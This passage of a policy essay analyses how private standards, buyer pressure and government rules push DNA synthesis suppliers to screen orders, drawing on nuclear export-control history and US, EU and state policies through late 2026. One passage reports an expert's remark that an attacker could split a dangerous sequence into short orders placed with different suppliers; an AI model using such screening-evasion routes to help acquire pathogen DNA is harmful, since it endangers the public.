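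Even so, regular test orders look like the cheapest way to keep suppliers honest. In the first table, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 1 percent to 50 percent cuts the necessary premium from $20 an order to 40 cents. Sentinel Bio wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030.

But publishing the results would tell attackers which suppliers to order from. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify a lax supplier. Shapiro's mechanism, however, depends on customers leaving a supplier that fails, which they can't do if they don't know which one failed. The nuclear institute gets around this by keeping its reports private while making sure that the people with power over a plant know how it did. Those who test DNA suppliers could do the same by sending results in confidence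 to each supplier's largest customers. A drug company that kept buying after a bad report would find this very hard to explain after an attack, so it would have a strong reason to act on the report. It would also have a reason not to request reports in the first place.

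## Suppliers in countries with weak law

Customers enforce a private standard by taking their orders elsewhere, and a drug company can drop a supplier in Shanghai as easily as one in Boston. A country's courts and inspectors usually have no authority abroad, so private standards may matter most in countries with weak laws.

### What a private standard adds where there is no other rule

A country with a powerful government can still have weak law in this sense. According to Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, China's rules sort pathogens into four classes by how infectious and harmful they are, and govern how laboratories collect, transport, store and use them. Gene synthesis can produce new genes and microbes that fit none of the classes, so Wang, Sun and Zhang want new tools to supplement such lists, and perhaps gradually replace them.

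Other countries lack these rules or don't enforce them. *Private Legal Enforcement in Global Commerce* (Klein, 2007) quotes an article by Blair, Williams and Lin, who think private inspectors and certifiers may already be substituting for law in developing countries whose courts are absent or inadequate.

A standard that buyers impose loses little of its effect where courts are weak. Suppose, in the earlier $1 trillion example, that suppliers expect to pay nothing after a disaster, instead of 1 percent of the harm, and that buyers would lose $500 billion in a shutdown. The buyers would still want about $70 million spent on checks, half the best level. That would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7,100 if every supplier obeyed.

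The realistic alternative to a private standard is often no rule at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, finds that United Nations members have taken natural pandemics seriously but have taken no comparable steps on gene editing and synthetic biology. Van der Kley argues that states have had little interest in regulating the technologies that could produce biological weapons because such weapons have mostly failed on the battlefield.

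Unfortunately, weak law also makes a private standard harder to impose, because it raises both the critical mass and a supplier's gain from cheating.

### Access to foreign buyers

Pressure on a supplier in a country with weak law has to come from abroad. If the supplier wants to sell to European or American drug companies that insist on screening, it has to screen, whether or not its own government requires it. How well this works depends on how much it sells to those companies.

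The supplier in the earlier example sold 20 batches of DNA a year and made $5 million. Suppose it operates in a country with no screening law. If it adopts the standard, checking every customer would cost it $1 million a year. It would also lose $2 million by driving away domestic customers who buy two batches, leaving it with $2 million. If it refuses the standard, it keeps its domestic customers but loses the strict foreign ones.

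| Batches sold to strict foreign buyers, out of 20 | Yearly profit under the standard | Yearly profit without it | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $5 million | Refuses |
| 2 | $2 million | $3 million | Refuses |
| 4 | $2 million | $1 million | Adopts |
| 6 | $2 million | Loss of $1 million | Adopts |

The supplier accepts strict foreign buyers' terms once they buy more than three of its 20 batches. If they buy more than five, it can't stay open without them.

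The foreign buyers also have to notice cheating. If they take six batches, the supplier can promise to screen, skip the checks and earn $5 million a year until the buyers find out and it has to close. At 10 percent interest, it will screen only if the buyers have at least a 15 percent chance of catching it each year. Test orders could achieve that, but a supplier might check foreign orders carefully and fill local ones without checks, so the testers would need to pose as local customers. The owner could also set up a second company that sells at home without checks, unless the foreign buyers' contracts cover everything he owns.

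Suppliers that sell only at home, or to foreign customers who don't care about the standard, face none of this pressure. They may even gain customers who leave suppliers that follow it, and an attacker would be among those customers. The standard would still leave the attacker fewer suppliers to choose from, which might help an intelligence agency that knew which ones to watch.

Foreign buyers have less influence over a supplier as its home market grows. If the supplier's domestic sales rose from 14 batches to 50, and the checks still drove away one domestic order in seven, it would lose about seven batches by keeping the standard and six by dropping it. Western governments could also end the pressure by discouraging their drug companies from buying in that country.

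### The Chinese DNA firms

Maurer's best example comes from the standards dispute of 2009. Within weeks of the German association's meeting in Cambridge, he writes, two large Chinese companies announced they would comply with its code. He presumes they wanted to keep access to Western markets, especially to the big drug companies.

The evidence from the time is thin. Bionity's announcement *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (November 2009) names one Chinese company, Shanghai Generay Biotech, as the first signatory from outside the association. Lok reported that it was uncertain whether the rest of the industry would follow. Signing also required little of a firm. The association was still developing a certificate for firms that followed the code, and nobody seems to have published evidence on whether Generay's staff reviewed its orders as the code required.

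GenScript, one of the five founders of the rival consortium, fits the theory at least as well. The company started in 2002 and put its research and manufacturing headquarters in Nanjing in 2004, according to its *Gene Synthesis Service Handbook* (2022). By its own count, it has served customers in more than 100 countries and regions (GenScript 2025), so it would have a lot to lose if strict buyers left. But as a founder, it may have joined to influence the rule as much as to satisfy customers. Neither company's choice is much evidence about Chinese suppliers that sell mainly at home.

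### Leybold before and after Iraq

Germany's export law was weak in the 1980s. Leybold, a vacuum-equipment maker later called Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, sold to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were outside international inspection. Albright (2002), in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*, cites an Iraqi official's trip report as evidence that Leybold staff knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq never bought the foundry, Leybold denied knowingly helping any weapons programme, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecution.

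Other sales seem to have come more from ignorance. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) describes two welding machines that ended up in Iraq's centrifuge programme. Iraqi buyers routinely disguised what they wanted equipment for, and Leybold conceded that neither German law nor the attitude of its own staff had encouraged anyone to check. United Nations inspectors also found Leybold vacuum pumps in the Iraqi desert in 1991. *A Go-to-Market Strategy* (Olson, Finlay and Mufti, 2013), a Stimson Center report, says that no country's export controls covered those pumps at the time.

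Leybold replaced its management in October 1990 and opened an export control office in May 1991. In March 1992 its board adopted a charter that put non-proliferation ahead of commercial interests. Staff had to answer 26 questions about a customer, such as whether it was offering unusually good terms or kept Leybold's employees out of parts of its plant. The shipping department could not release anything without the control office's signature. The company also kept a database of refused requests. After it turned India down for one item, a trading company in Bangkok and then a firm in Moscow asked for the same item, and Leybold refused both.

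The charter went well beyond what the law required. In 1992 Leybold refused to sell an Israeli nuclear research centre spare parts for about 100 pumps it had supplied over 20 years, although German law allowed the sale. It also refused to start up a furnace it had sold to India for civilian use, and had to pay a substantial penalty. Leybold told the Indians that American officials had "strongly advised" against the work, but admitted that the United States had no jurisdiction over it.

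Engelhardt and Maurer attribute Leybold's reform to the American government's purchasing power. Albright's more detailed history includes open criticism from the Defense Department and the CIA, and significant losses of business in Japan and the United States, but no withheld government orders. In both accounts, customers in rich countries seem to have mattered. Olson and colleagues trace the reform to the discovery of the pumps in Iraq, but the new managers had taken over before the inspectors arrived. German law was also changing, and it made a named senior executive at each company personally accountable for illegal exports. Leybold therefore reformed under public and private pressure at once, and the history can't show how much each contributed.

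The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in its first years. Hund and Seward interviewed Ralf Wirtz, the company's head of trade control, for *Broadening Industry Governance to Include Nonproliferation* (2008), a study from an American government laboratory. He estimated that Leybold had turned away about €25 million in component sales between 1993 and 2003, and said that competitors filled most of the orders it refused: "There is almost always one who will supply." His American colleague was amazed at how little small firms did to comply with export rules.

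The theory predicts this result for a strict policy that no anchor firm extends to other suppliers. The refusals may still have been useful, because Leybold reported suspicious inquiries to the German authorities and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. A competitor that quietly filled the order would have left no such record. The policy also lasted. Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017), a customer form, still explained why the company wanted to know where its products were going.

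Leybold's compliance staff couldn't identify front companies on their own, so they depended on governments for that information. But they found that Germany and the United States had no central database of such companies and classified much of what the two governments knew. A supplier whose government collects no such intelligence would be even worse off.

### The reactor exporters

A few large suppliers can also impose conditions on customers in countries with weak law. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear power plants adopted a voluntary code, the Principles of Conduct, which Olson and colleagues count among industry's noteworthy efforts. Under the code, an exporter should be satisfied that the customer's country has an inspection agreement with the IAEA before it signs a contract. It should also be satisfied that the country has nuclear laws and a regulator, or will have them before the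 reactor receives its fuel.

The exporters were responding to a real gap in controls. Hund and Seward (2011) warned in *Self-Regulation to Promote Nonproliferation* that many countries starting nuclear power programmes lacked the means to control sensitive materials. A reactor maker with staff on site may also know better than its own government whether the customer is ready to control these materials.

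The reactor exporters' code calls for public law in the customer's country rather than trying to replace it. It also serves the exporters' interests, because it calls for the usual nuclear liability rules, which protect the company that built the plant. Each exporter judges for itself whether a country qualifies. The code can have force because few companies build reactors, so a refused customer has few alternatives. One state-backed exporter with easier terms would undo it. A similar code for vacuum pumps would have less force because there are far more sellers.

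### The Khan network and the duty to control exports

In early 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had helped the nuclear programmes of Iran, Libya and North Korea. Olson and colleagues write that it preyed partly on legitimate manufacturers and shipping companies in a dozen countries. Several of those countries had export controls, so weak law was only part of the problem.

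One of the network's suppliers shows the limits of market pressure. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya on an order that came through Dubai, at a time when Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports. Malaysian police reported that the company thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. No drug or electronics company could have threatened to drop the supplier over this order, because the network itself was the customer.

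Middlemen also get past careful suppliers. Wirtz told Hund and Seward that buyers of this kind know the regulations and order goods that need no licence. Middlemen also obtain parts for simpler weapons. In 2005 a circuit made in Minnesota was found in an unexploded roadside bomb in Iraq, after passing through dealers in Singapore and then through Iran. A supplier's foreign customers could not have told from their own orders where its other products went.

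The United Nations Security Council responded to the Khan affair within months by adopting Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution binds every member state to account for and protect materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, police its borders, and control exports and transit, with penalties for violations. Governments are also supposed to tell industry what the law requires. In principle, these requirements close the gap that private standards try to fill.

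Many states have done little to carry out the resolution. In 2008 Hund and Seward called its enforcement a work in progress, and in 2011 they wrote that the momentum for better rules had slowed, perhaps because no nuclear terrorism had occurred. The Security Council committee that monitors the resolution collects reports and arranges help, but it can't punish a state that does nothing. The resolution also requires only "appropriate" and "effective" controls. A government that lets anyone buy made-to-order DNA has arguably broken its duty, but it can reply that it considers its laboratory rules appropriate.

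Poor enforcement of the resolution strengthens the argument for private standards, but the example of the Khan network weakens it. Customers can discipline a supplier that has a reputation and a foreign market to protect. Khan's buyers also used small workshops and trading companies that had neither, and only a government can search their premises or prosecute their owners.

### Rules made abroad

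Private standards of this kind usually begin with companies in rich countries that want to please customers there, but the people who have to follow them often live elsewhere. Maurer concedes that this is probably the strongest argument against the standards' legitimacy.

He begins his defence by arguing that large companies that avoid competing on price still compete on reputation, and that shoppers who dislike a company's conduct can quickly switch brands. He calls these shoppers a "shadow electorate" and observes that about as many Americans regularly shop at the chain store Target as vote in midterm elections. An executive who imposed a rule that the public hated would lose customers, much as a politician would lose votes.

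A coffee grower in Ethiopia can't influence private standards as a customer the way a Target shopper can. Maurer defends applying the standards to such growers by arguing either that good results justify the rule, or that private decision-making is at least as democratic as the local institutions it displaces. He admits the second argument is much more persuasive when producers in poorer countries have a large share of the power. The coffee industry came fairly close to that. Producers helped draft its common code and could walk out of the talks, and its association later elected its leaders. The World Wildlife Fund and Unilever, by contrast, didn't consult fishermen when they began their standard for sustainable fishing.

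Competition is a weaker check on standards against weapons, because few patients know who made the DNA behind their medicine. A drug company could require far too little screening, or set rules that exclude honest laboratories in poor countries, without losing sales. But Maurer expects people to disagree less about this goal than about logging or wages, since nearly everyone wants to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Countries that had no say in the rule would also lose people in an epidemic.

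Leybold's refusals show that the agreement is incomplete. India had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty and thought it was entitled to its furnace. Its atomic energy department wrote of its "sense of shock". The public alternative has a similar weakness, because the 15 members of the Security Council wrote Resolution 1540 for all other countries.

India at least had a contract, and Leybold had to pay for breaking it. When a supplier refuses a DNA order from a university in a poor country, the university usually has no contract to enforce and no official to appeal to. Maurer suggests giving weak groups better access to government agencies, courts and public opinion, so that they have more power when they threaten to leave a standards body. That could help Chinese gene suppliers, whose membership is valuable to standards bodies. It would do little for a laboratory that orders a few genes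 a year, because its departure would not weaken a standards body.

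## How private standards and public rules affect each other

When firms adopt a private standard, a government has usually already made a rule on the same subject, or the firms expect it to. Both existing and expected rules can make the private standard stricter or weaker. For example, Leybold rewrote its export rules while Germany was tightening its export law, and StarKist changed its tuna buying in the same year that Congress defined "dolphin-safe".

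### Agreements made under threat of a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) model a regulator who offers an industry a voluntary pollution target while the legislature considers a compulsory one. The industry accepts if meeting the target would cost less than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

The same reasoning applies to the $1 trillion example. Suppose suppliers expect to pay nothing after a disaster, and Congress is considering a law that would make them spend $99 million on checks. If the suppliers think the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, they will accept any voluntary standard that costs up to about $30 million.

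| Chance that the law passes | Most expensive standard suppliers accept | Chance of a disaster under that standard | Chance of a disaster if everyone waits for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | 1 in 600 | 1 in 105 |
| 30% | $30 million | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 140 |
| 60% | $59 million | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 100% | $99 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Unless the law is certain, the agreement is much safer than waiting for Congress. But these are the best bargains the government could strike. If a law has a 30 percent chance of passing, officials would be better off accepting almost any standard that costs more than about $400,000 than waiting, so a well-organised industry might not have to offer much more than that. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that the result depends on how serious the threat of a law is and who has the bargaining power.

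In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covered viruses that shared at least 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the seven firms that formed the first consortium in 2006 wanted to avoid more laws like this one and to have sensible rules in place before anything went wrong.

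The threat of regulation soon weakened. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and a rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials who considered its report in 2007 chose voluntary guidelines instead, because these were easier to update and needed no regulator. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, suppliers who could see that no law was coming had little reason to do much voluntarily.

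In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2008) model an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax. In the model, enough firms join a voluntary agreement to meet the target, and the rest stay out and pay nothing.

Suppose a law would cost each of ten DNA suppliers $9.9 million, and Congress will pass it unless the industry spends $30 million on checks. If four firms join an agreement to fund the checks, each pays $7.5 million. If one left, the other three would have to pay $10 million each and would prefer the law, which would cost the firm that left more than staying. If a fifth firm joined, any of the five could leave without ending the agreement, so one would. The agreement therefore has four members, and the other six firms check nothing.

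If four firms follow a private standard and six do not, the four may still cut pollution enough to make a river as clean as the government wanted, although this is unfair to them. In the DNA industry, the same split leaves six suppliers that will sell to anyone. A threat against the industry as a whole can therefore produce a lot of screening without reducing a risk that depends on the least careful supplier, so the threat has to apply to each firm separately.

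### When a weak public rule displaces a stricter private one

A legal minimum makes cheating on a private standard less tempting, but it can also undermine the standard, an effect economists call crowding out. Suppliers that accepted a $30 million standard to avoid a law lose that reason to keep it once the government publishes a $5 million standard and shows no interest in going further. Buyers may also demand less. A drug company that wants its suppliers to do something, but doesn't know how much, can ask them only to follow the official guidelines.

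Maurer argues that governments should let private and public efforts run in parallel so that officials can learn from private trials which precautions firms can afford. Outsiders learned this from the dispute over human review.

The main drawback of this approach is delay. Suppose the probabilities in the example are yearly, and the industry spends $9 million a year on checks when the best level is $99 million. Every year the government waits for better evidence saves $90 million in checks but adds $900 million to the expected harm. Waiting is worth it only if a hasty rule would be badly wrong, or would stop the private work that might produce a better one.

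Tucker argued in Issues in Science and Technology that formal regulations took too long to write and were too hard to change in a fast-moving field. He preferred voluntary guidelines that governments would reinforce with policies to encourage responsible behaviour.

### The federal guidelines of 2009 and 2010

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* on 27 November 2009, eight days after the five large suppliers announced their consortium and its protocol. The voluntary guidance advised suppliers to compare each stretch of 200 letters in an order with known sequences, and to investigate the order if the closest match was a pathogen or toxin that the government already regulated.

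This "best match" rule was weaker than the private one in an important respect. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that members of the consortium had a person check the complete list of matches for anything worrying, while the federal rule classified an order by a single match. The federal text went further in describing warning signs to look for in customers, and its comparison was more fine-grained than the consortium's.

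Scientists who met to discuss the draft in January 2010 objected to the 200-letter cut-off and questioned whether screening only for regulated agents was enough. The final version, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), asked suppliers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, though still for dangerous stretches of 200 letters. The department rejected a comparison that looked beyond the closest match because it would have taken much more expert time and nobody had clear criteria for deciding when to investigate.

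The first reason is odd, because firms with about 80 percent of the world's capacity had just promised to pay experts to do something similar. A longer private trial could have shown officials how much time the reviews took. The second reason is stronger, because human reviewers at different companies could well have been reaching different decisions about the same gene.

The consortium soon moved toward the government's version. In January 2010 it announced that the draft was largely consistent with its own protocol and said it would test and implement the details that differed. According to Epstein and colleagues, many in the industry were relieved to have a standard at last, while some complained that it was less strict than what companies already did.

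Work on stricter private rules seems to have stopped for several years. The consortium didn't publish the second version of its protocol until 2017, and it said the purpose was to help ensure compliance with the federal guidance. It published a third version in September 2024, after the government had revised its own rules.

This is limited crowding out, because the private rule stopped getting stricter but did not fall to the federal level. The 2017 protocol kept human review for ambiguous matches and covered pathogens that the American guidance left out. The 2024 version required members to keep screening records for eight years, while the government required only three. The federal draft may not have caused the pause, since the German association and the consortium had already arrived at nearly the same rule and had little left to gain by outdoing each other.

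### From advice to a condition of funding

The guidelines stayed voluntary, even for researchers funded by federal grants. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed them anyway. According to the study, federal grantees and contractors bought a very large share of the country's double-stranded DNA, so restricting where they could buy it would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply.

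California tried this on a small scale, using its buying power much as the supermarkets had. A 2022 law required the California State University system to buy genes only from suppliers with safeguards against misuse, and to consider adopting the consortium's criteria.

The federal government followed in 2024 with the framework that it paused a year later. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they screened their orders. Each supplier could choose its own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), which published guidance for suppliers and a list of those that had made the declaration. At first suppliers had to check for dangerous stretches of 200 letters. From 13 October 2026 they would have had to check for dangerous stretches as short as 50 letters, and for dangerous genes from pathogens that the government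 didn't regulate.

The framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later an executive order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and for eighteen months it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues write that the order rescinded the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found no explicit mention of a rescission in the order, and the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would "revise or replace" the framework. In October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) warned companies that the 50-letter stage was about to begin and that the promised guidance still had not appeared.

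The advocacy group ARI had warned about such reversals in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which argued that "policy whiplash" between administrations could undermine the market incentives for suppliers to invest in screening, and asked Congress to put the funding rule into law. Suppliers that bought new software in early 2025 to satisfy the framework gained an advantage that lasted nine days.

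Private work continued during the gap. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group that grew out of the consortium, had released its first standards for dangerous sequences by September 2025, and suppliers could volunteer for outside testing from October. This gives some support for having private standards and public rules at the same time, because the private standard didn't depend on the outcome of the last election.

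### The national policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another organisation's grant, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy will take full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in.

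To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on weapons threats, describes further terms. NIST will keep the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks. Software operators will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved, apart from limited offline use.

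| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Shortest dangerous sequence to look for | 200 letters | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 |
| Who confirms that a supplier screens | Nobody | The supplier | NIST |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | 3 years | At least 8 years |

The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. That law lets whistleblowers sue and keep part of what the government recovers, so a laboratory manager who notices an uncertified purchase has a financial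 reason to report it.

### Why a funding condition works like an anchor firm

In the earlier example, a supplier that sold 20 batches of DNA a year would have lost money if a customer that bought eight of them had left. NSTM-6 puts the supplier in the same position if those eight batches go to federally funded universities. No single university buys much, but the policy makes thousands of small buyers act like one anchor firm.

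The grant condition also gets around two obstacles that private buyers face. Universities have little reason of their own to demand strict screening, but they fear losing their grants. And because the government sets the condition, universities don't have to make the kind of agreement among themselves that antitrust law forbids.

Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that if federal money goes only to suppliers that screen, screening "becomes an advantage." Such a rule was still a proposal at the time.

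The government has some advantages over a drug company as an enforcer. NIST can test suppliers for everyone, which no single drug company has much reason to pay for, and the FBI receives the reports.

### What the funding condition misses

A drug company that wanted to protect itself would insist on a clause covering all of a supplier's customers, but NSTM-6 has nothing as strong. It asks officials to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and NTI finds no mechanism for enforcing this. A supplier that serves both universities and private firms may decide that one set of procedures is cheaper than two, but it could also keep a quicker service for customers who spend their own money.

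Suppliers that sell only to private customers have no reason to seek certification, and there may be enough of these customers to keep such suppliers in business. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. If DNA purchases followed the same pattern, privately funded buyers would account for 25 of every 100 units of American demand, more than the 15 that a lax supplier needed in the invented market.

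The government's share of demand is even smaller worldwide. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put American buyers at 30 to 40 percent of the world market for synthetic DNA, and cite an estimate that about 75 percent of American life-science research has federal funding. Multiplying the two suggests that federal funding supports 22 to 30 percent of world demand. The true figure is probably lower, because drug companies buy a great deal of DNA with their own money. The estimate is close to the share of the American lumber market that favoured the Forest Stewardship Council's wood, which was far too small for those buyers to impose a standard.

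Drug companies could close much of the gap by buying only from certified suppliers too. If the certificate were based on NIST's tests, they wouldn't need to know which precautions work. They could then add the clause the government left out, requiring the supplier to screen everyone.

The policy's coverage also has gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* in which American specialists gave the policy qualified praise. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it a welcome start that would make DNA harder to misuse, but noted that an attacker might split a dangerous sequence into orders too short for the rule to cover and place them with different suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in laboratories. She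 also said that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Only a statute can reach privately funded buyers and their suppliers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced such a bill in January 2026, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers to people in the United States, however the buyer is funded.

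The bill would also address orders divided among suppliers. Suppliers would send information about possibly dangerous orders to a shared system that could recognise the pieces without exposing customers' secrets. Under the private standards, suppliers still hesitate to tell one another whom they have refused, and the shared system would solve this problem. Inspectors would audit suppliers and send them test orders at random intervals.

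A court could fine a company at most $750,000. The supplier in the earlier example saved $1 million a year by skipping its checks, so it would save more than it paid in fines even if it were sure to be caught once a year. It would have more to fear from a court order to stop, or from losing its approved status and with it every federally funded customer. But most suppliers could at least pay a fine of this size, unlike damages for an epidemic.

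S. 3741 would replace the government's existing voluntary guidelines on screening. It contains no clause that overrides state law, and it would not stop a private body from asking for more than the bill requires. The bill leaves out American suppliers that sell only to foreign customers, and NTI wants Congress to include them.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). It seems to be the bill that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and describes as narrower than the Senate's. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

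Some states have tried to set rules on their own. In February 2026, Marc Berman introduced California's Assembly Bill 1864, which would require screening by suppliers and equipment makers in the state. An October article by Mehta and Hopkins still listed it as a bill, along with a New York proposal from 2025. Maryland considered a certification scheme with fines of up to $1,000 a day in 2021, but its sponsors withdrew it after the state's technology council argued that the subject needed federal rules. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, credits California for acting but worries that customers could easily route orders around a patchwork of state laws.

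### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

The most demanding proposal is the Biotech Act, which the European Commission put forward in December 2025. It would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, whoever its customers are. Mehta and Hopkins report that member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. A company with $200 million in sales could owe $10 million, more than 13 times the American maximum. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027.

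Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of the year before, with some additions. For instance, suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because the governing parties disagree about its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

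China has no national screening requirement, although its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the consortium. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American purchasing rules can make up for such gaps, because foreign suppliers must comply to sell to American customers. They think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

Screening half of all orders is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can choose where to buy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and find that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. They attribute this mostly to governments that haven't considered the subject yet, and see little active opposition. If they are right, many of these suppliers might start screening when asked and given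 the tools.

### Why suppliers ask for regulation

In June 2026 leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for a law to make screening compulsory. The think tank FAI helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, former security officials and the heads of several AI companies among the other signatories. Two large suppliers, Twist and Ginkgo, have also endorsed bills on screening.

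A supplier that already screens has reason to want a law that makes every supplier screen. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on checks and loses another $1 million in profit because customers go to competitors that don't screen. The law would add almost nothing to its costs and could win back the lost orders. A private standard could do this only if large buyers enforced it.

The law would also protect the supplier from other people's mistakes. Gammack writes that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work, and Engelhardt and Maurer include this fear of backlash in their model. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that standard checks help protect the industry in court.

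*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that many members of the industry favour compulsory screening. But its evidence comes from interviews with companies and with scientists who had already spoken out for legislation. Firms that skip screening have little reason to tell a researcher, so nobody knows how many suppliers share this view.

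Established suppliers may also like a law because it would burden newcomers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to suit themselves. Several free screening programmes now exist, which should make the software cheap even for a start-up, but they don't reduce the cost of hiring an expert to judge suspicious orders.

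### Why unclear rules make suppliers resist enforcement

Companies that ask for a law may also resist strict penalties. Beal and Alexanian (2025) explain why in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. Biologists often can't say whether a given gene is dangerous, and no government has told suppliers how to decide. A cautious supplier risks losing honest customers who think the gene is harmless, while a permissive one risks a penalty from officials who think it is dangerous. Without a clear standard, a supplier's safest course is to oppose strong enforcement.

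Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing an ambiguous gene order would annoy the customer and cost a supplier $15,000 in future profit, while shipping it could lead to a $750,000 fine. Financially, the supplier should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 50 chance that officials will disagree with a decision to ship. It will therefore turn away a lot of legitimate research, and it has good reason to lobby against the fine. If an official list settled whether the gene was dangerous, the supplier would avoid both losses.

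Suppliers have long wanted such a list. When commenters asked the health department for one in 2010, it replied that nobody could yet write objective criteria for genes outside the regulated agents. In 2020, commenters complained that companies were applying the guidance inconsistently because there was still no official list.

Beal and Alexanian propose that the industry start with cases where experts agree. When the consortium analysed sets of test sequences, experts agreed about roughly 76 percent and disputed only 5 percent. The rest were too poorly studied to classify. A standard can therefore sort sequences into those to pass, those to flag, and a grey area in which no supplier should face a penalty for an honest decision. Regulators could begin enforcing the standard for the clear cases while research continued on the others.

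One proposal would have industry write the standard for screening DNA orders, because governments lack the staff to assess individual sequences and security officials tend to favor caution that would obstruct legitimate research. Rules that were too strict in one country could also send customers to suppliers in another. Companies that see an advantage in screening would adopt the standard first, and others would follow when a certificate helped them win business. By then most of the industry would gain from penalties on companies that still refused, and a government could impose them without much opposition.

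This is close to Maurer's case for parallel efforts, in which the private standard prepares the way for a public one. It also has a weakness common throughout the history of private standards, because the firms that will have to obey the rule also write it. A company could enlarge the grey area by disputing more sequences. The scheme is also less developed for screening customers than for screening sequences, because people still have to talk to each other to decide whether a buyer is legitimate.

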